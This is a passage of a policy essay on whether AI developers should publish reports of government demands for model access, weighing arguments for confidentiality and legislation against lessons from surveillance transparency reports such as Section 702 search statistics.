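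A proposal at Microsoft did better, winning over 26% of the vote in 2025. It asks the company to assess how well it detects misuse of its AI and cloud services by customers such as armed forces. Shareholders vote on it again on 8 December 2026. In *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a filing by Investor Advocates for Social Justice, supporters say that Microsoft at first failed to notice that the Israeli military was storing mass surveillance data on Palestinians in its cloud. A second review found this only after journalists had reported misuse.

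Employees have asked for more specific information. In February 2026 unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft called for transparency about contracts with the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration agencies. In April more than 600 Google employees wrote to the company's chief executive (Quartz, *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai*, 2026). They wanted Google to disclose its current Pentagon contracts in full and to set up an ethics board, with employees on it, to review new ones. They also wanted it to refuse all classified work, because otherwise harmful uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them".

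A report on government demands for model access would only partly satisfy these requests. Investors mostly want to know how governments use a product, and Google's employees have good reason to doubt that a company can find out, because Anthropic can see little of Claude Gov. A developer can more easily report what a government asked for, because officials have to ask the developer. Readers could learn from the report that an agency sought a model with fewer refusals, but usually not what the agency did with it.

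### The case for confidentiality

Serving officials have said little in public about why demands for model access should stay secret. Anne Neuberger, a former official, has made a fuller argument about how the government and AI companies should deal with each other. She became the NSA's first chief risk officer shortly after Snowden's leaks and was later a deputy national security adviser under President Biden. In *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026), written for the think tank CNAS, she argues that only the government is responsible for keeping the country safe, so companies, which are not accountable for protecting it, should not impose limits beyond those that Congress and the courts have set.

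On this view, Anthropic overreached. Neuberger writes that if the company thought surveillance law was inadequate, it should have told Congress what AI could do and argued for new legislation. She accepts that agencies have to work "in the shadows", but thinks the agencies themselves should explain enough about their methods for an informed citizen to believe that they act within the constitution. She also thinks that legality is too low a standard, because lawmaking lags behind technology, and that officials should ask whether a use is wise.

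Neuberger's argument counts against company vetoes more than against company reports. If a developer reports that the Pentagon asked for unrestricted use, the Pentagon still makes the decision, and the report may help voters and Congress judge it. Neuberger doesn't discuss such reports, but someone who shares her premises could reply that a company chooses what to publish and when, and can use publicity as pressure in a negotiation.

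Confidentiality is also useful in dealings between agencies and their suppliers. Neuberger points out that AI companies don't see classified intelligence about threats, while the government knows less than they do about how models fail, for example by changing their answers to please the user. She wants a permanent version of the meetings that followed Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret drone footage. She says those meetings rebuilt trust and led to the Pentagon's first principles for responsible AI. Officials might speak less freely in such meetings, or make fewer requests in writing, if any request could end up in a report.

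Events in 2026 support this worry only modestly. OpenAI published parts of its contract with the Pentagon, and the two later agreed on further changes. But OpenAI chose which parts to publish, so its experience is weak evidence of what would happen if a developer also had to disclose the requests it refused.

#### How small disclosures add up

The broadest security argument is that facts that are harmless on their own can be revealing together, which American lawyers call the mosaic theory. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of researchers and institutions that had taken part in a secret research programme decades earlier. The justices accepted that a foreign government could learn a lot from which sources of information interested the agency, and that minor details could help it piece together others.

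A count of demands for model access could work the same way. Suppose a developer reported that one defence agency had asked for a custom model with fewer refusals on hacking tasks. An adversary would learn that the agency planned to use AI for hacking, which supplier it preferred and roughly when it started. If the next report showed no such demand and a competitor's report showed one, the adversary could infer that the agency had switched suppliers. These figures would be much easier to interpret than Google's count of subpoenas because there are only a few frontier AI developers and a few likely customers.

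An entry about early access could also reveal that an unannounced model exists. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026) estimates that the leading companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones early in the year. The think tank worries that foreign governments will steal these models. It proposes that developers report on them to the NSA, the Treasury and other offices, perhaps monthly, and include benchmark scores and known vulnerabilities. It does not propose a public version, and publishing a list of an unreleased model's weaknesses would be dangerous.

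Supporters of publishing can answer part of this objection by proposing a delay. With a lead of about two months and a government review of up to 30 days, most of the models in a report published six months later would already be public. Delay helps less with a custom model that an agency uses for years, or with a release that the government wants to stop altogether. Companies could also group agencies or give ranges, though readers would then learn less.

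Another difficulty is that the mosaic argument could justify withholding almost anything, since almost any fact might help someone. Anthropic used the same reasoning about citizens' privacy in a warning, quoted in Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?*, that AI can assemble scattered, "individually innocuous data" into a picture of a person's life. AI presumably makes it easier to assemble facts about governments too, so the risk from small disclosures may be growing. But the US government has already announced much of what an adversary would want to know, including its demand for "any lawful use" and the names of its suppliers. The argument is stronger for technical details and dates than for the existence of a policy.

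#### The reasons for not publishing the August framework

The White House had a good opportunity to argue for secrecy when it withheld its framework for reviewing new models. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the White House did not respond when asked for its reasons. Officials had told AI companies that they planned a public event to promote the framework.

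A Semafor columnist argued that the real purpose of the reviews is to give the government early knowledge of what new models can do. That knowledge could be valuable for cyber attack and defence, so a government would want to keep it private. The columnist also thought the framework concealed very little, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, but conceded that secret tests for medicines or cars would not inspire confidence.

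This explains why the government would keep test results and methods secret, but it is a less convincing reason for withholding the rules on which companies must do what, and when. Critics on the right objected to that part in particular. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, criticised the secrecy. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition from left and right was asking for publication, and notes that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of its preview.

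Secrecy may also work against the government's aim of getting companies to volunteer their models. Semafor's industry sources feared that companies outside the briefing would not do so because they didn't know enough about the terms. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote in October that it was still unclear who has access to the text and whether a participating developer may also share its models with other governments.

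The non-profit Protect Democracy obtained 132 pages of records through a lawsuit, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

Agencies have also become less open about their own tests. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's main AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on AI models while the June executive order took effect. Neuberger's case for confidentiality depends on the government explaining what it does, but here the government paused one of the ways it had been doing so.

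### The case for law and legislatures

Many civil-liberties groups supported Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon but thought the country should not depend on companies like it. EFF argued in March 2026 that contract negotiations between large companies and the government were deciding how much privacy people had, and that both sides had poor records on civil liberties. It said Congress and the courts should impose the limits. To support this, it quoted an interview in which Amodei said, "I actually do believe it is Congress's job."

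The argument most relevant to reporting comes from a 2026 *Guardian* column, *Congress must prevent AI surveillance. The Anthropic feud proves it*, by Ashley Gorski and Patrick Toomey, lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). They wrote that people's rights should not depend on contracts that the parties can secretly change at any time. The executive branch also often decides in secret what counts as lawful, so a promise of "lawful use" may mean little. They want Congress to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, and to limit the government's use of AI.

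If Gorski and Toomey are right, an accurate account of a company's contract can become misleading a month after the company publishes it. A half-yearly report might show the change, but only if the company counted a revised contract as a new demand.

People with quite different politics reach similar conclusions. The Cato Institute argued in April that Congress should settle the policy questions behind the dispute, and proposed rules on how agencies may use government data and when they need a warrant. Strover (2026), in *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics*, warned against treating any company as the hero, since the military already used Anthropic's products widely. In a joint letter, the Alliance for Secure AI, Common Cause and Young Americans for Liberty asked congressional committees to summon Hegseth. They wrote that Americans should not have to rely on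 a private company as "the last line of defense" for their rights, according to Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026).

#### What six senators asked the companies

Mark Warner and five other senators tried to get answers directly. On 25 March 2026 they wrote to OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and xAI, and asked for replies by 3 April. The letters, which Senator Warner's office (2026) published, contain nine questions. Among other things, the senators wanted to know:

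- which models the company had supplied to the Pentagon, on what systems and at what levels of classification, with the option of replying by classified courier
- whether anyone had trained or tested those models for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, or for bulk surveillance of Americans
- whether the contract required human supervision of autonomous military operations, and what enforceable protections it contained against unlawful surveillance
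- whether engineers with security clearances could alert company leaders without clearances to possible misuse
- when the company would tell Congress about unlawful or unethical use, and whether its contract restricted it from doing so

The senators wrote that ultimate responsibility for binding rules "rests with Congress", but that companies could reasonably insist on their own safeguards in the meantime.

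A report on model access would answer several of these questions. The letters also suggest that Congress knew little about these contracts. The senators wrote that OpenAI had "reportedly" agreed to military use of its model, and they cited a Reuters article on the dispute with Anthropic. Legislators need information about such contracts to oversee them, and in this case they seem to have gotten much of it from the press.

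Unlike a public report, a company's answer to a letter can be classified, which would address much of the concern about adversaries. But the senators' letters set a deadline without mentioning any penalty for missing it, and no company appears to have published its answers.

#### The gap before legislation

Congress has not acted, which is the weakness of relying on it. EFF notes that a bill to stop the government from buying personal data passed the House in 2024 but failed in the Senate. Nolan reports that Representative Trahan is co-sponsoring the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework, but a bill gives no one a right to information until it becomes law.

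This is why several groups that prefer legislation also defend what companies do in the meantime. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued that a company's advocacy for limits is critical because existing law does not adequately protect people from AI surveillance (ACLU and CDT, 2026). Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026) likewise calls contractual restrictions essential while legal checks are missing.

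These groups object to relying on companies to set the limits. None of them argues against company reports, and EFF spent years pressing internet companies to publish figures on government demands. Their position is compatible with publishing as long as nobody treats a report as a substitute for a rule. The remaining disagreement is over whether a campaign for voluntary reports would draw attention away from legislation or supply the evidence that legislators need.

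Governments could also publish reports themselves. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) asks states to keep a public inventory of how their agencies use AI, and cites a 2024 US inventory as an example. The records needed to report on early access should also exist, because the August framework requires detailed logs of who uses a model during a review, according to Axios. But Ross observes that governments rarely disclose their own surveillance. The Nordic countries are an exception, and from 2029 the US judiciary plans to disclose when judges authorise wiretaps that use spyware. Because such disclosure is rare, GNI still considers voluntary company reports essential.

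#### The European Union's published powers

A public law, the AI Act, gives the European Union the power to demand access to models. Under Article 92, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether it complies with the law, or if the Commission needs to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can request access through an API, the interface that lets other software use a model, or by further technical means, including source code. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for failing to provide access. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the developer risks a fine if it doesn't comply.

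Anyone can read these rules before the Commission uses them, so a developer that receives a European request can check it against the published conditions and go to court if the request doesn't meet them. By contrast, Anthropic says the American letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave no details of the security concern, and press accounts of the request to limit GPT-5.6 mention no legal power.

The AI Act solves only part of the problem. It excludes AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not govern a European defence ministry's demand for a custom military model. The Act sets out what the Commission may ask for, but Article 92 does not require anyone to publish individual requests, so the public would need a report from the Commission or the developers to learn how often the Commission makes them.

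### Facts that divide the three views

Much of the disagreement is about facts, and the history of surveillance reports provides evidence on some of them. Supporters of publishing expect governments to behave differently when companies publish how many demands they receive, while those who prefer legislation doubt that anything short of a binding rule will change much. Even if the reports did not restrain governments, they could still have been worthwhile for informing the public, unless journalists, courts and legislators could have learned the same things from leaks and lawsuits.

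The case for confidentiality depends partly on how much information gag orders and reporting bands kept out of those reports, and on whether the omissions protected real secrets or only spared the government embarrassment. For AI, it also depends on which demands a developer could lawfully mention. If secrecy law covers most military requests, a voluntary report will contain little even if the company wants to disclose more, and only Congress could change that.

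The other open questions are practical. Companies would need a definition of "demand" that covers an official's telephone call as well as a signed order, without counting every sales meeting. Outsiders would need a way to check that a developer had not left out the most important demands.

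## Did surveillance reports change what governments did?

Published figures lead governments to send fewer demands for user data, or narrower ones with a better legal basis, only if three things happen in turn. The figures must reveal something about how agencies behave. Journalists, campaigners, legislators or judges must notice the figures and put pressure on the agencies. That pressure must then lead to new rules, or make officials more careful without them.

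Surveillance reports can fail to change what governments do at any step between publication and a government's response. Newspapers may write about Google's figures while the police keep sending the same subpoenas, so evidence that people use the reports does not show that governments respond to them.

### What makes a disclosure effective

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examines eighteen "targeted transparency" policies, which require organisations to publish facts about themselves, such as company accounts, nutrition labels and school report cards. It found that the information was often incomplete, hard to understand or irrelevant to the people who needed it, and that the policies frequently failed or backfired.

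*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes a successful transparency policy as an "action cycle". An organisation publishes new information, people change what they do in response, and the organisation notices their reaction and changes its own behaviour. The paper's example of success is Los Angeles County, where restaurants have had to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window since 1997. Restaurants with high grades earned more and those with a C earned less. Hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses.

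They conclude from such cases that disclosure works only if users routinely consider the information when they choose and disclosers routinely consider users' reactions when they manage. Restaurant grades work because diners see them at the door and owners see the effect on revenue. Disclosure of medical errors in American hospitals failed, even though a 1999 estimate put the deaths from such errors at 44,000 to 98,000 a year. Most patients ignored the hospital report cards and relied on their doctors and families, and regulators struggled to get accurate records of mistakes that few people had witnessed.

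Fung and colleagues also say that a policy has effects if it changes anyone's behaviour, but is effective only if the change significantly advances the policy's purpose.

Surveillance reports fit this model badly. A restaurant displays its own grade, but a telephone company publishes figures about the police. Customers who dislike the figures can switch to another company, which gives the company a reason to respond, but the police have little reason to respond unless a judge, a legislator or a superior acts on the figures. The cycle could therefore work well between companies and their customers without affecting what the police demand. An officer drafting a request, or a judge considering one, also does not have last year's totals in front of them. And the model assumes a law that makes every organisation report in the same format, whereas most companies report on government demands voluntarily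 and choose their own format.

### Companies changed, but governments mostly did not

Christopher Parsons, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, asked whether company reports had made a difference in Canada. The first version of his work, a draft paper from January 2015, covered the reports of four Canadian telecommunications companies. Citizen Lab's *Christopher Parsons on the effectiveness of telecommunications transparency reports* (2015) summarizes the work. Canadian agencies had no legal duty to disclose the full extent of their telecommunications surveillance, and the government's annual reports contained contradictory trends.

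Parsons compared the company reports with goals set by civil-society groups, academics and the companies themselves. These included putting surveillance figures in context, making it legitimate for companies to publish them, and answering customers' concerns about how their data reached the government. The company reports gave fuller totals than the government's own reports but were only somewhat effective at meeting these goals. Readers could see how many requests a company had received, but not how much data each type of request could yield. Parsons wanted the companies to adopt a common format and publish the handbooks that tell police how to request data and interception.

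*The (In)effectiveness of Voluntarily Produced Transparency Reports*, Parsons's finished paper from 2017, applied the model of Fung, Graham and Weil to telecommunications companies' reports. It concluded that the reports had changed how companies behaved and had attracted the interest of outside groups, but had been "largely ineffective in prodding governments to behave more accountably". According to the paper's abstract, in Citizen Lab's *Chris Parsons on the (in)effectiveness of voluntarily produced transparency reports* (2017), companies may revise their reports to include more information, but this does not necessarily lead governments to reveal more about their own activities.

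This result is to be expected, because companies publish the reports but campaigners most want to change governments. It also doesn't establish that transparency reports don't work, since Parsons mainly asked whether governments became more open and accountable. An agency could have stayed just as secretive while sending fewer or better-justified requests, and the study would not have shown it. Canadian companies had also been publishing reports for only about three years, which is a short time to change a government.

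Parsons also found that Canadian companies routinely left voluntary help with surveillance out of their reports. A common format would not solve this, because every company could still omit such help. An AI developer could likewise publish every formal order it received but leave out arrangements like the one Anthropic made so that Claude would refuse fewer of a health agency's prompts.

#### Thirteen companies in three countries

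A report may also fail to influence a government because the report itself is poor. *Mixed traditions* (Ballard and Parsons, 2022) graded the reports that thirteen telecommunications companies had published by June 2020. Six of the companies were Canadian, four were American and three operated in Britain. A company fulfilled a criterion if it met at least 75% of the criterion's items, and partly fulfilled it if it met between 50% and 74%.

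| Criterion | What Ballard and Parsons looked for | Fulfilled | Partly | Not fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granular | Types and numbers of requests, share answered, customers affected | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Available | Regular publication and a page with past reports | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Confirmable | A promise to tell customers, and ways for them to find out more or complain | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Internal signalling | How the company handles requests, and why | 5 | 5 | 3 |
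| External signalling | The laws involved, and how agencies must apply | 9 | 3 | 1 |

Most companies could explain the law, but they did much worse at giving customers information they could act on. Nine of the thirteen reports didn't mention a policy of telling customers about requests, and a tenth, from the Canadian company Sasktel, ruled one out. Only AT&T, Verizon and Telefónica gave all the numerical detail the study looked for.

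The weaknesses varied by country. American companies regularly published detailed figures but offered customers few ways to learn whether a request had affected them. British law prevented companies from publishing statistics on domestic interception warrants, so they explained legal powers instead, and in 2016 Vodafone published a 147-page legal annex. These documents were hard to maintain. Vodafone had not published a new disclosure statement since 2015, and BT left a four-year gap. In Canada, Bell Canada published no report, and Shaw and Videotron gave some figures only as a range from 0 to 100, which could mean they had received no requests.

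Ballard and Parsons also found that some companies responded to critics. After sharp criticism, Verizon began stating in its reports that it would tell users about requests unless the law forbade it. TekSavvy, a smaller Canadian provider, published its first report as an open letter answering critics, one of whom co-wrote the study. It continued to change its policies in response to questions. Telus, by contrast, had published the same limited information since it started reporting.

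These are changes in companies' behaviour, as in Parsons's earlier work. Ballard and Parsons did not test whether better reports made governments more accountable, and they call this perhaps the most important question for later research. Their scores help readers judge how well a company reports, but AT&T's detailed figures may have influenced the police no more than Shaw's ranges did.

### Why rising totals do not prove failure

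The number of demands seems an obvious test of whether publishing restrains governments, and by that test publishing has failed, since Meta's and OpenAI's totals are both rising. Ross writes that more authorities are making more demands of companies, often in good faith, as they investigate crime and harm online.

But companies also have more data to hand over, and Singh (2020) notes in *A Spotlight on Transparency* that government requests increased as companies collected and stored more. Growth in the number of users can also raise the total. If a company receives 10,000 requests in a year when it has 100 million users and 20,000 in a later year when it has 300 million, the total doubles, but requests per million users fall from 100 to about 67. Police may also need data in a larger share of their cases if more crimes leave evidence online, even if they are just as careful about when they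 ask for it.

Even a rate per user would not show whether publishing changed what agencies did, because it would have to be compared with the demands they would have sent if nobody had published. Companies that don't publish would be the natural comparison, but they provide no figures. A falling total would also be ambiguous. Agencies might be sending fewer but broader requests, or they might have obtained direct access, which lets a state use a data stream without asking the company each time and so leaves no requests to count. Ross reports that participants in GNI's discussion saw a worrying trend towards direct access.

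Government figures raise the same problem. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies, publishes an estimate of how many people are targeted under Section 702. The estimate was 129,080 for 2017, according to HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities*. For 2025 it was 349,823, or 2.7 times as many, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). It has risen every year since ODNI began publishing it, except in 2020, probably in part because of the pandemic.

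Publication did not stop this growth, though it may have slowed it. ODNI attributes changes in the figure to world events, technology, targets' behaviour and the agencies' priorities. Congress also broadened the law in 2024, adding information about international drug trafficking to what the agencies may collect.

### The FBI's searches for Americans

ODNI also publishes the number of times the FBI searched for Americans in data collected from foreign targets, and that number fell steeply. When a foreign target exchanges messages with an American, the agencies collect the American's messages too. The FBI receives part of this data, covering about 3% of the targets in 2025, and its staff can search it for an American's name, telephone number or email address. Critics call these "backdoor searches" because the government would normally need a court's approval to read an American's messages.

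In the table below, the figures for 2021 to 2023 also appear in a report by The Record, a news site, and those for 2024 and 2025 come from ODNI. Each year runs from December to November.

| Year | FBI searches for Americans | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | – |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

Fung and colleagues' model fits this case better than company reports, because the government is publishing figures about its own conduct. But Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* reports that the FBI first revealed the number in 2022, after years of resisting calls to do so. By then the FBI had made most of the changes that could explain the largest fall.

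#### What happened before publication

One investigation inflated the 2021 figure. FBI analysts looking into attempts to hack critical infrastructure ran about 1.9 million searches for potential victims, according to the Dayton Daily News. Even without those searches, the number fell by almost nine-tenths the following year, from roughly a million.

Court criticism and the internal rules that followed provide most of the remaining explanation. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, reports that from about 2016 the department's lawyers found more and more improper searches, often because FBI staff misunderstood the rules. In 2018 the special court that oversees this surveillance ruled that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated both the law and the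 Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches.

The FBI began requiring a written justification for each search, but the violations continued. Staff searched for information about people arrested during the 2020 protests, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In September 2021 the court called the problems "substantial and persistent".

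The most important change may have been to a default search setting. The FBI's systems had included Section 702 data in every search unless the user excluded it, so some staff searched it without knowing. The FBI reversed this setting in June and August 2021. It also began to require a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches, and in the autumn it replaced a menu of ready-made justifications with a box where staff had to write their own. The inspector general attributes the reforms of 2021 and 2022 to court orders and instructions from the department's leaders.

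These overseers had powers that a published count of demands for model access would not give its readers. Department lawyers could examine individual searches and the reasons for them, and the court could refuse to approve the FBI's procedures.

#### What the changed count does and does not explain

The FBI also changed how it counted searches. It originally counted every search, which gave a total of up to 3.4 million for 2021, but now counts each distinct search term once, however often staff used it. ODNI says the change was a response to feedback on the first published figures, so publication did influence the government here, though only in how it presented the numbers.

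The new method does not explain the steep fall, because the table uses it for every year. But some critics' comparisons mix the old and new methods. Just Security describes a drop from around 200,000 searches in 2022, counted the old way, to 57,094 in 2023, counted the new way. Under the new method, the 2022 figure is 119,383.

The new count can still exceed the number of Americans involved. If staff run a batch of 50 terms and one relates to an American, the FBI's system counts all 50. One American may also account for several terms, such as a name, a passport number and two email addresses.

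#### The 2024 law and the missing searches

Publicity may have had more influence on the later decline. The Record reports that searches for Americans became the main topic of the 2024 debate on renewing Section 702, after the public learned that the FBI had searched for January 6 defendants, racial-justice protesters and a member of the House Intelligence Committee. These accounts of particular abuses seem to have mattered more than the annual total.

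A proposal to require a court's approval before officials could read the results of a search for an American failed in the House by one vote. Congress instead passed a law that requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve each such search and the Justice Department to audit it. The law also bans most searches made only to find evidence of a crime. Several provisions made existing FBI policies into law. The number of searches then fell by 90% in a year, and the inspector general found that breaches of the rules had also become much rarer.

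But the new totals omit some searches. In August 2024 the department's lawyers learned of a filtering tool that let FBI staff pick out people who had been in contact with a foreign target and read their communications. The FBI did not treat this as a search, so it did not count or audit it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says a court opinion from March 2025 revealed the problem. The FBI switched the tool off in early 2025, so the totals for both 2024 and 2025 are incomplete. Just Security argues that the true numbers are unknown.

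A year later the court objected to filtering tools again. The American Prospect (2026) credits *The New York Times* with revealing this in April 2026. As with the first tool, readers could not have learned of the problem from the annual count, because it could include only what the agencies recognised as searches.

Some of the fall in searches may also be unwelcome. FBI staff and department lawyers told the inspector general they worried that agents were avoiding searches they ought to run. Just Security quotes the inspector general's term "audit fatigue" to describe agents who find the approvals burdensome or fear discipline for a mistake. Reports that discourage improper demands could also discourage proper ones, and the total number of demands would not show which kind had fallen.

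#### How both sides use the newest figures

The FBI made 7,413 searches about Americans in 2025, a third more than the year before. In 3,934 of them, the American was a target or subject of an FBI investigation, and in 786 the FBI was searching mainly to protect the person. Of the 2025 searches, 28% returned any Section 702 data, down from 38% in 2024.

The government now cites its figures on FBI searches as evidence of reform. ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a fact sheet on the FBI's improvements since the 2024 law, shows a 94% drop in searches from 2022 to 2025, though more than half of that drop came before the law passed. Just Security uses the same numbers against the government, arguing that if the FBI runs only a few thousand searches a year, courts could handle the warrant applications that the government had said would overwhelm them.

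Policymakers have therefore used the figures in their decisions, as the model requires, but the figures have not settled the argument over Section 702. The law expired in June 2026, though existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew it before the new Congress meets. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates, who have long sought a warrant requirement, oppose renewal without major reforms.

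### The best cases for influence

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 is the clearest American case in which transparency reports were part of a change in the law. Singh writes that many internet and telecommunications companies pushed for the right to report national security demands after Snowden's leaks, and that the Act gave them this right.

The companies began their campaign for better reports after the leak. Google's earlier reports may have helped, because they gave the companies an established practice to extend and made the gap in it easy to see. But so many companies joined only because they had lost their customers' trust. The Act also ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, a programme the public had learned about from Snowden rather than from a company report.

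The Act made the government more open about its own activities. ODNI had started to publish statistics in June 2014, and the Act made some of them compulsory. Congress added further requirements in two later laws. These changes go beyond what Parsons found in Canada, although Snowden's leaks probably contributed more to them than company reports did. Until 2024, the law also exempted the FBI from reporting its searches for Americans, so the government did not have to publish the most controversial number. Surveillance did not decrease as the government became more open, since the number of Section 702 targets rose.

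Companies tend to credit their reports with more influence. David Lieber, a privacy lawyer at Google, told a New America panel in 2019 that the reports had helped hold governments accountable and informed policy debates. Lieber was well placed to know how legislators used Google's figures, but he was also defending his employer's practice, and Google helps fund New America.

Outside the United States, the best evidence is of people using the reports. Bolo Bhi's lawsuits in Pakistan are a strong example because a court can order officials to stop, but Ross cites no ruling that did so. The lawsuits show that lawyers consider the figures worth citing, but not whether any official has changed course. In Hong Kong, a university centre has tracked the government's requests to internet providers since 2014, according to Singh, which is also evidence of attention rather than of a change in what the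 government did. In Latin America, a survey of company practices led to more dialogue with civil-society groups and to better company reports, the same kind of change that Parsons found in Canada.

The best example of a practical effect may be the company in Ross's account that changed how it collected and kept user data. Its records of demands gave it a reason to do so, and a government cannot obtain data that a company no longer has. No agency had to become more restrained. AI developers could likewise delete chat records sooner, but demands for model access would be much harder to address this way because the government wants the model itself, which the developer must keep to stay in business.

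## What did the public learn from them?

Surveillance reports seldom restrained governments, but they may still have informed the public. How well they did so depended on who read them, whether those readers could draw accurate conclusions from the figures, and whether companies kept publishing. One year's figures mean little without earlier ones for comparison.

### Who reads the reports

No survey or experiment appears to have measured how many people read transparency reports or what they understand from them, and companies don't seem to know either. In 2014 and 2015, Working Group 3 of the Freedom Online Coalition, a partnership of 28 governments, consulted officials from seven governments and staff of eight companies, including Google, Facebook and Vodafone. According to its report, *Privacy and Transparency Online* (2015), both the officials and the companies had trouble working out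 who their audience was and how to communicate with it.

Ross writes that the reports are most useful to non-profits, journalists and academics. People at GNI's 2026 discussion had the impression that these readers now use the reports less often and less closely. The fact that companies don't hear from readers is weak evidence of a decline, because groups such as Bolo Bhi and the Paradigm Initiative can use the figures without telling the companies. Ross suggests that such groups start telling the companies when they use the reports.

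An ordinary customer has less reason to read a report. Someone who wants to know whether the police have asked for their own records can't find out from a national total, and needs a notice from the company. Even people who care about privacy may ignore the reports when they choose a product. In Nextgov's 2019 article *Tech Companies Are Quietly Phasing Out a Major Privacy Safeguard*, a woman who helped draft California's consumer privacy law said she gave transparency reports "very little" attention when shopping. The journalist who interviewed her admitted to having let a subscription renew with Clear, an airport-screening company that holds customers' fingerprints and had never published a report.

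The closest research is on tools that show people the data a company holds about them. *'Surprised, Shocked, Worried'* (2022) tested a Facebook page that lists what other businesses have sent Facebook about a user. Before the study, 85% of participants had never heard of it. After using it, they considered Facebook more honest, but they trusted it less to use their data predictably and felt less comfortable with the data collection. By contrast, Farke, Balash and colleagues (2021), in *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?*, surveyed 153 people about Google's My Activity page. Most were surprised by how much Google had recorded, yet they came away less concerned about it.

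Disclosure can evidently make people more or less trusting, but neither study covered government requests. Both tools show people their own records, so a report about police demands for strangers' data would probably attract even less interest.

Most people who hear about the figures probably hear about them from the news, which can be misleading. Fortune (2015) criticised the coverage of a Twitter report in which requests rose from 2,871 to 4,363 in six months. The 52% increase meant little without the size of Twitter's user base and the names of the requesting authorities. Fortune said journalists rarely took the time to work out what such reports mean.

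Specialists don't always check the figures either. In *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters*, Bellon, Haller and colleagues (2024) gathered data on these letters from the US government and from the reports of 55 American companies. This took a great deal of effort because some companies had published their figures in blog posts, support-forum answers or blurry images, or behind links that no longer worked.

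Bellon and colleagues noticed that two official reports disagreed. For 2021, one gave 31,825 requests for information under NSLs, while the other gave 39,214, or 23% more. For 2019, somebody had typed 19,601 instead of 19,061 in one category. The researchers found no public comment on either discrepancy. The government corrected the 2019 figure after they reported it, and promised to correct the 2021 figure. Government statistics are easier to find than most company reports, so if nobody had compared two official totals for the same year, probably few people were checking the companies' figures.

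### Fourteen orders and 434 million call records

Even readers who find the relevant figure can misinterpret it. The best example is the programme that replaced the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. From November 2015, the agency needed a court order for each target.

ODNI's *Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Authorities* for 2018 explains how the programme worked. Suppose the court approves phone number A, which belongs to a suspected terrorist. A telephone company's records show that A called B. The NSA then submits B and learns that B called D. The agency therefore receives records about people two steps from the suspect, although the court approved only one number.

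In ODNI's example, the two steps cover seven phones, linked in six pairs, and each pair makes 500 calls. A call can produce two records, one for each end, so the agency receives 6 × 500 × 2 = 6,000 records. ODNI counts this as one order and one target. Real phones have many more contacts. If each phone had been in touch with 1,000 others, two steps from one target could reach about a million numbers.

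The table gives ODNI's figures for three years. The last column, records divided by orders, is only a rough average because some records received in one year came from orders approved the year before.

| Year | Orders | Targets | Call records received | Records per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40 | 42 | 151,230,968 | 3.8 million |
| 2017 | 40 | 40 | 534,396,285 | 13.4 million |
| 2018 | 14 | 11 | 434,238,543 | 31.0 million |

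The number of records more than tripled in 2017 and fell by 19% in 2018, even though the number of orders held steady in 2017 and fell by almost two-thirds the next year. Someone who looked only at the orders would therefore misjudge how this kind of surveillance changed.

The count of 434 million records, by contrast, overstates the number of people affected, because ODNI counts the same record again each time a company sends it, and includes marketing calls and foreign numbers. In May 2018 the NSA began deleting everything it had collected under the programme, after discovering that companies had sent it some records it had no authority to receive. It then resubmitted the approved numbers, so it may have counted some calls twice that year.

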